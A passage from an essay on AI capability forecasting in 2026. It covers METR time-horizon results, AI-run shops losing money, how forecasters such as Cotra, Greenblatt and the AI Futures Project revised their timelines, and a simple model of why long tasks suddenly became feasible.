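Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that have no simple check. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that are hard to train with reinforcement learning, such as deciding which question to study next.

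Other tests of practical work had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores of any model.

Wiblin describes how the company Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, and the café's fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two. Both stayed open, which earlier models could hardly have managed. Wiblin thinks models are improving at such messy work too, but no existing test can show whether the gap in performance between messy and tidy tasks is growing or shrinking.

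In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that it is growing. Naam compares 80% horizons on research work inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's chart that uses ECI scores. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

These ratios probably overstate the difference. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The 26.7-hour figure was also converted from another index, not measured by METR. METR's first 80% estimate for Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes in February. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would require doubling every month and a half, more than twice the speed METR found. Still, even a ratio of 33 is large, and it fits METR's earlier finding that contractors are much slower than people who already know the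 code.

### How forecasters revised their dates

In January, Cotra forecast a record time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, as a median, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. After Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and in March guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. Cotra's view changed partly because AI agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

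The November figure of about 40 hours is between the two forecasts. Another six weeks of growth at METR's rate would bring it to about 52 hours by the end of December, roughly twice the January median and half the March guess. Cotra was right that the first forecast was too low, but may have raised it too much after one striking model. METR's new tasks are not the ones Cotra was forecasting, so the forecasts can't be scored precisely.

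Greenblatt would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos Preview had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, according to the title of a 2026 post that Wiblin lists among the podcast's sources. This is consistent with his 2025 argument, in which he gave more weight to direct signs of faster AI research than to any single time horizon.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, rather than a new point on METR's chart. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic is several months ahead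 of the AI 2027 scenario. Many people had treated GPT-5's 80% horizon as refuting that scenario.

### Whether the 2025 updates were mistakes

The view that progress was slowing lasted only a few months as an account of software work. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later described them as powerful alien tools that were transforming the profession. Many other programmers reported the same change after trying Opus 4.5. Wiblin offers a simple explanation. A long task fails if the agent gets any essential step wrong, so once models made few enough mistakes per step, handing over a whole task suddenly became worthwhile. If a task has $n$ such steps and the chance of getting each one right is $q$, the chance of finishing is

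$$p = q^n$$

With 50 steps, raising $q$ from 97% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 22% to 61%, so users can see little benefit from steady progress for a long time and then a large benefit all at once. Their disappointment with GPT-5 is therefore understandable, but it is poor evidence of a plateau. Marcus's narrower claim, that models improve in some areas and not in others, has held up better, given the results on work that needs judgement.

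METR and others who said the trend held were right about 2025, but people who took this to mean that time horizons were doubling every 7 months would have badly underestimated the models of 2026. David Rein guessed in September 2025 that growth was on the faster trend. This guess was better, although Rein had very low confidence in it.

Greenblatt's central forecast was too slow, but not by a huge amount. Going from GPT-5's revised horizon to a 40-hour week in November 2026 takes 3.5 doublings in 470 days, or one every 135 days. He had calculated the same rate for 2025 but doubted it would last. He had also given a much faster pace a 25% chance, so growth above his central forecast doesn't by itself show that he was mistaken.

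His reasoning does have one weak point, which is how quickly the absence of a jump in 2025 should have lowered the chance of a later one. In the invented example used earlier to explain his update, the chance of a break falls from 30% to just under 10% after a year on the trend. That treats the break as something that would have shown itself by then. Suppose instead that half of the 30% was for a break in 2025 and half for a later one. If 2025 passes without a break, the chance of a later one is

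$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.70} \approx 18\%$$

The chance of a break still falls, but by much less. The commenter who objected that GPT-5 was not OpenAI's biggest possible model in effect made this point. If Wiblin is right about Mythos Preview, a much bigger model brought a jump the following spring.

The rest of the error came from the data. Growth after o3 looked slow on METR's original tasks, so Greenblatt had good reason to expect a slower pace. The revised tasks, on which growth looked faster, came out five months after his forecast.
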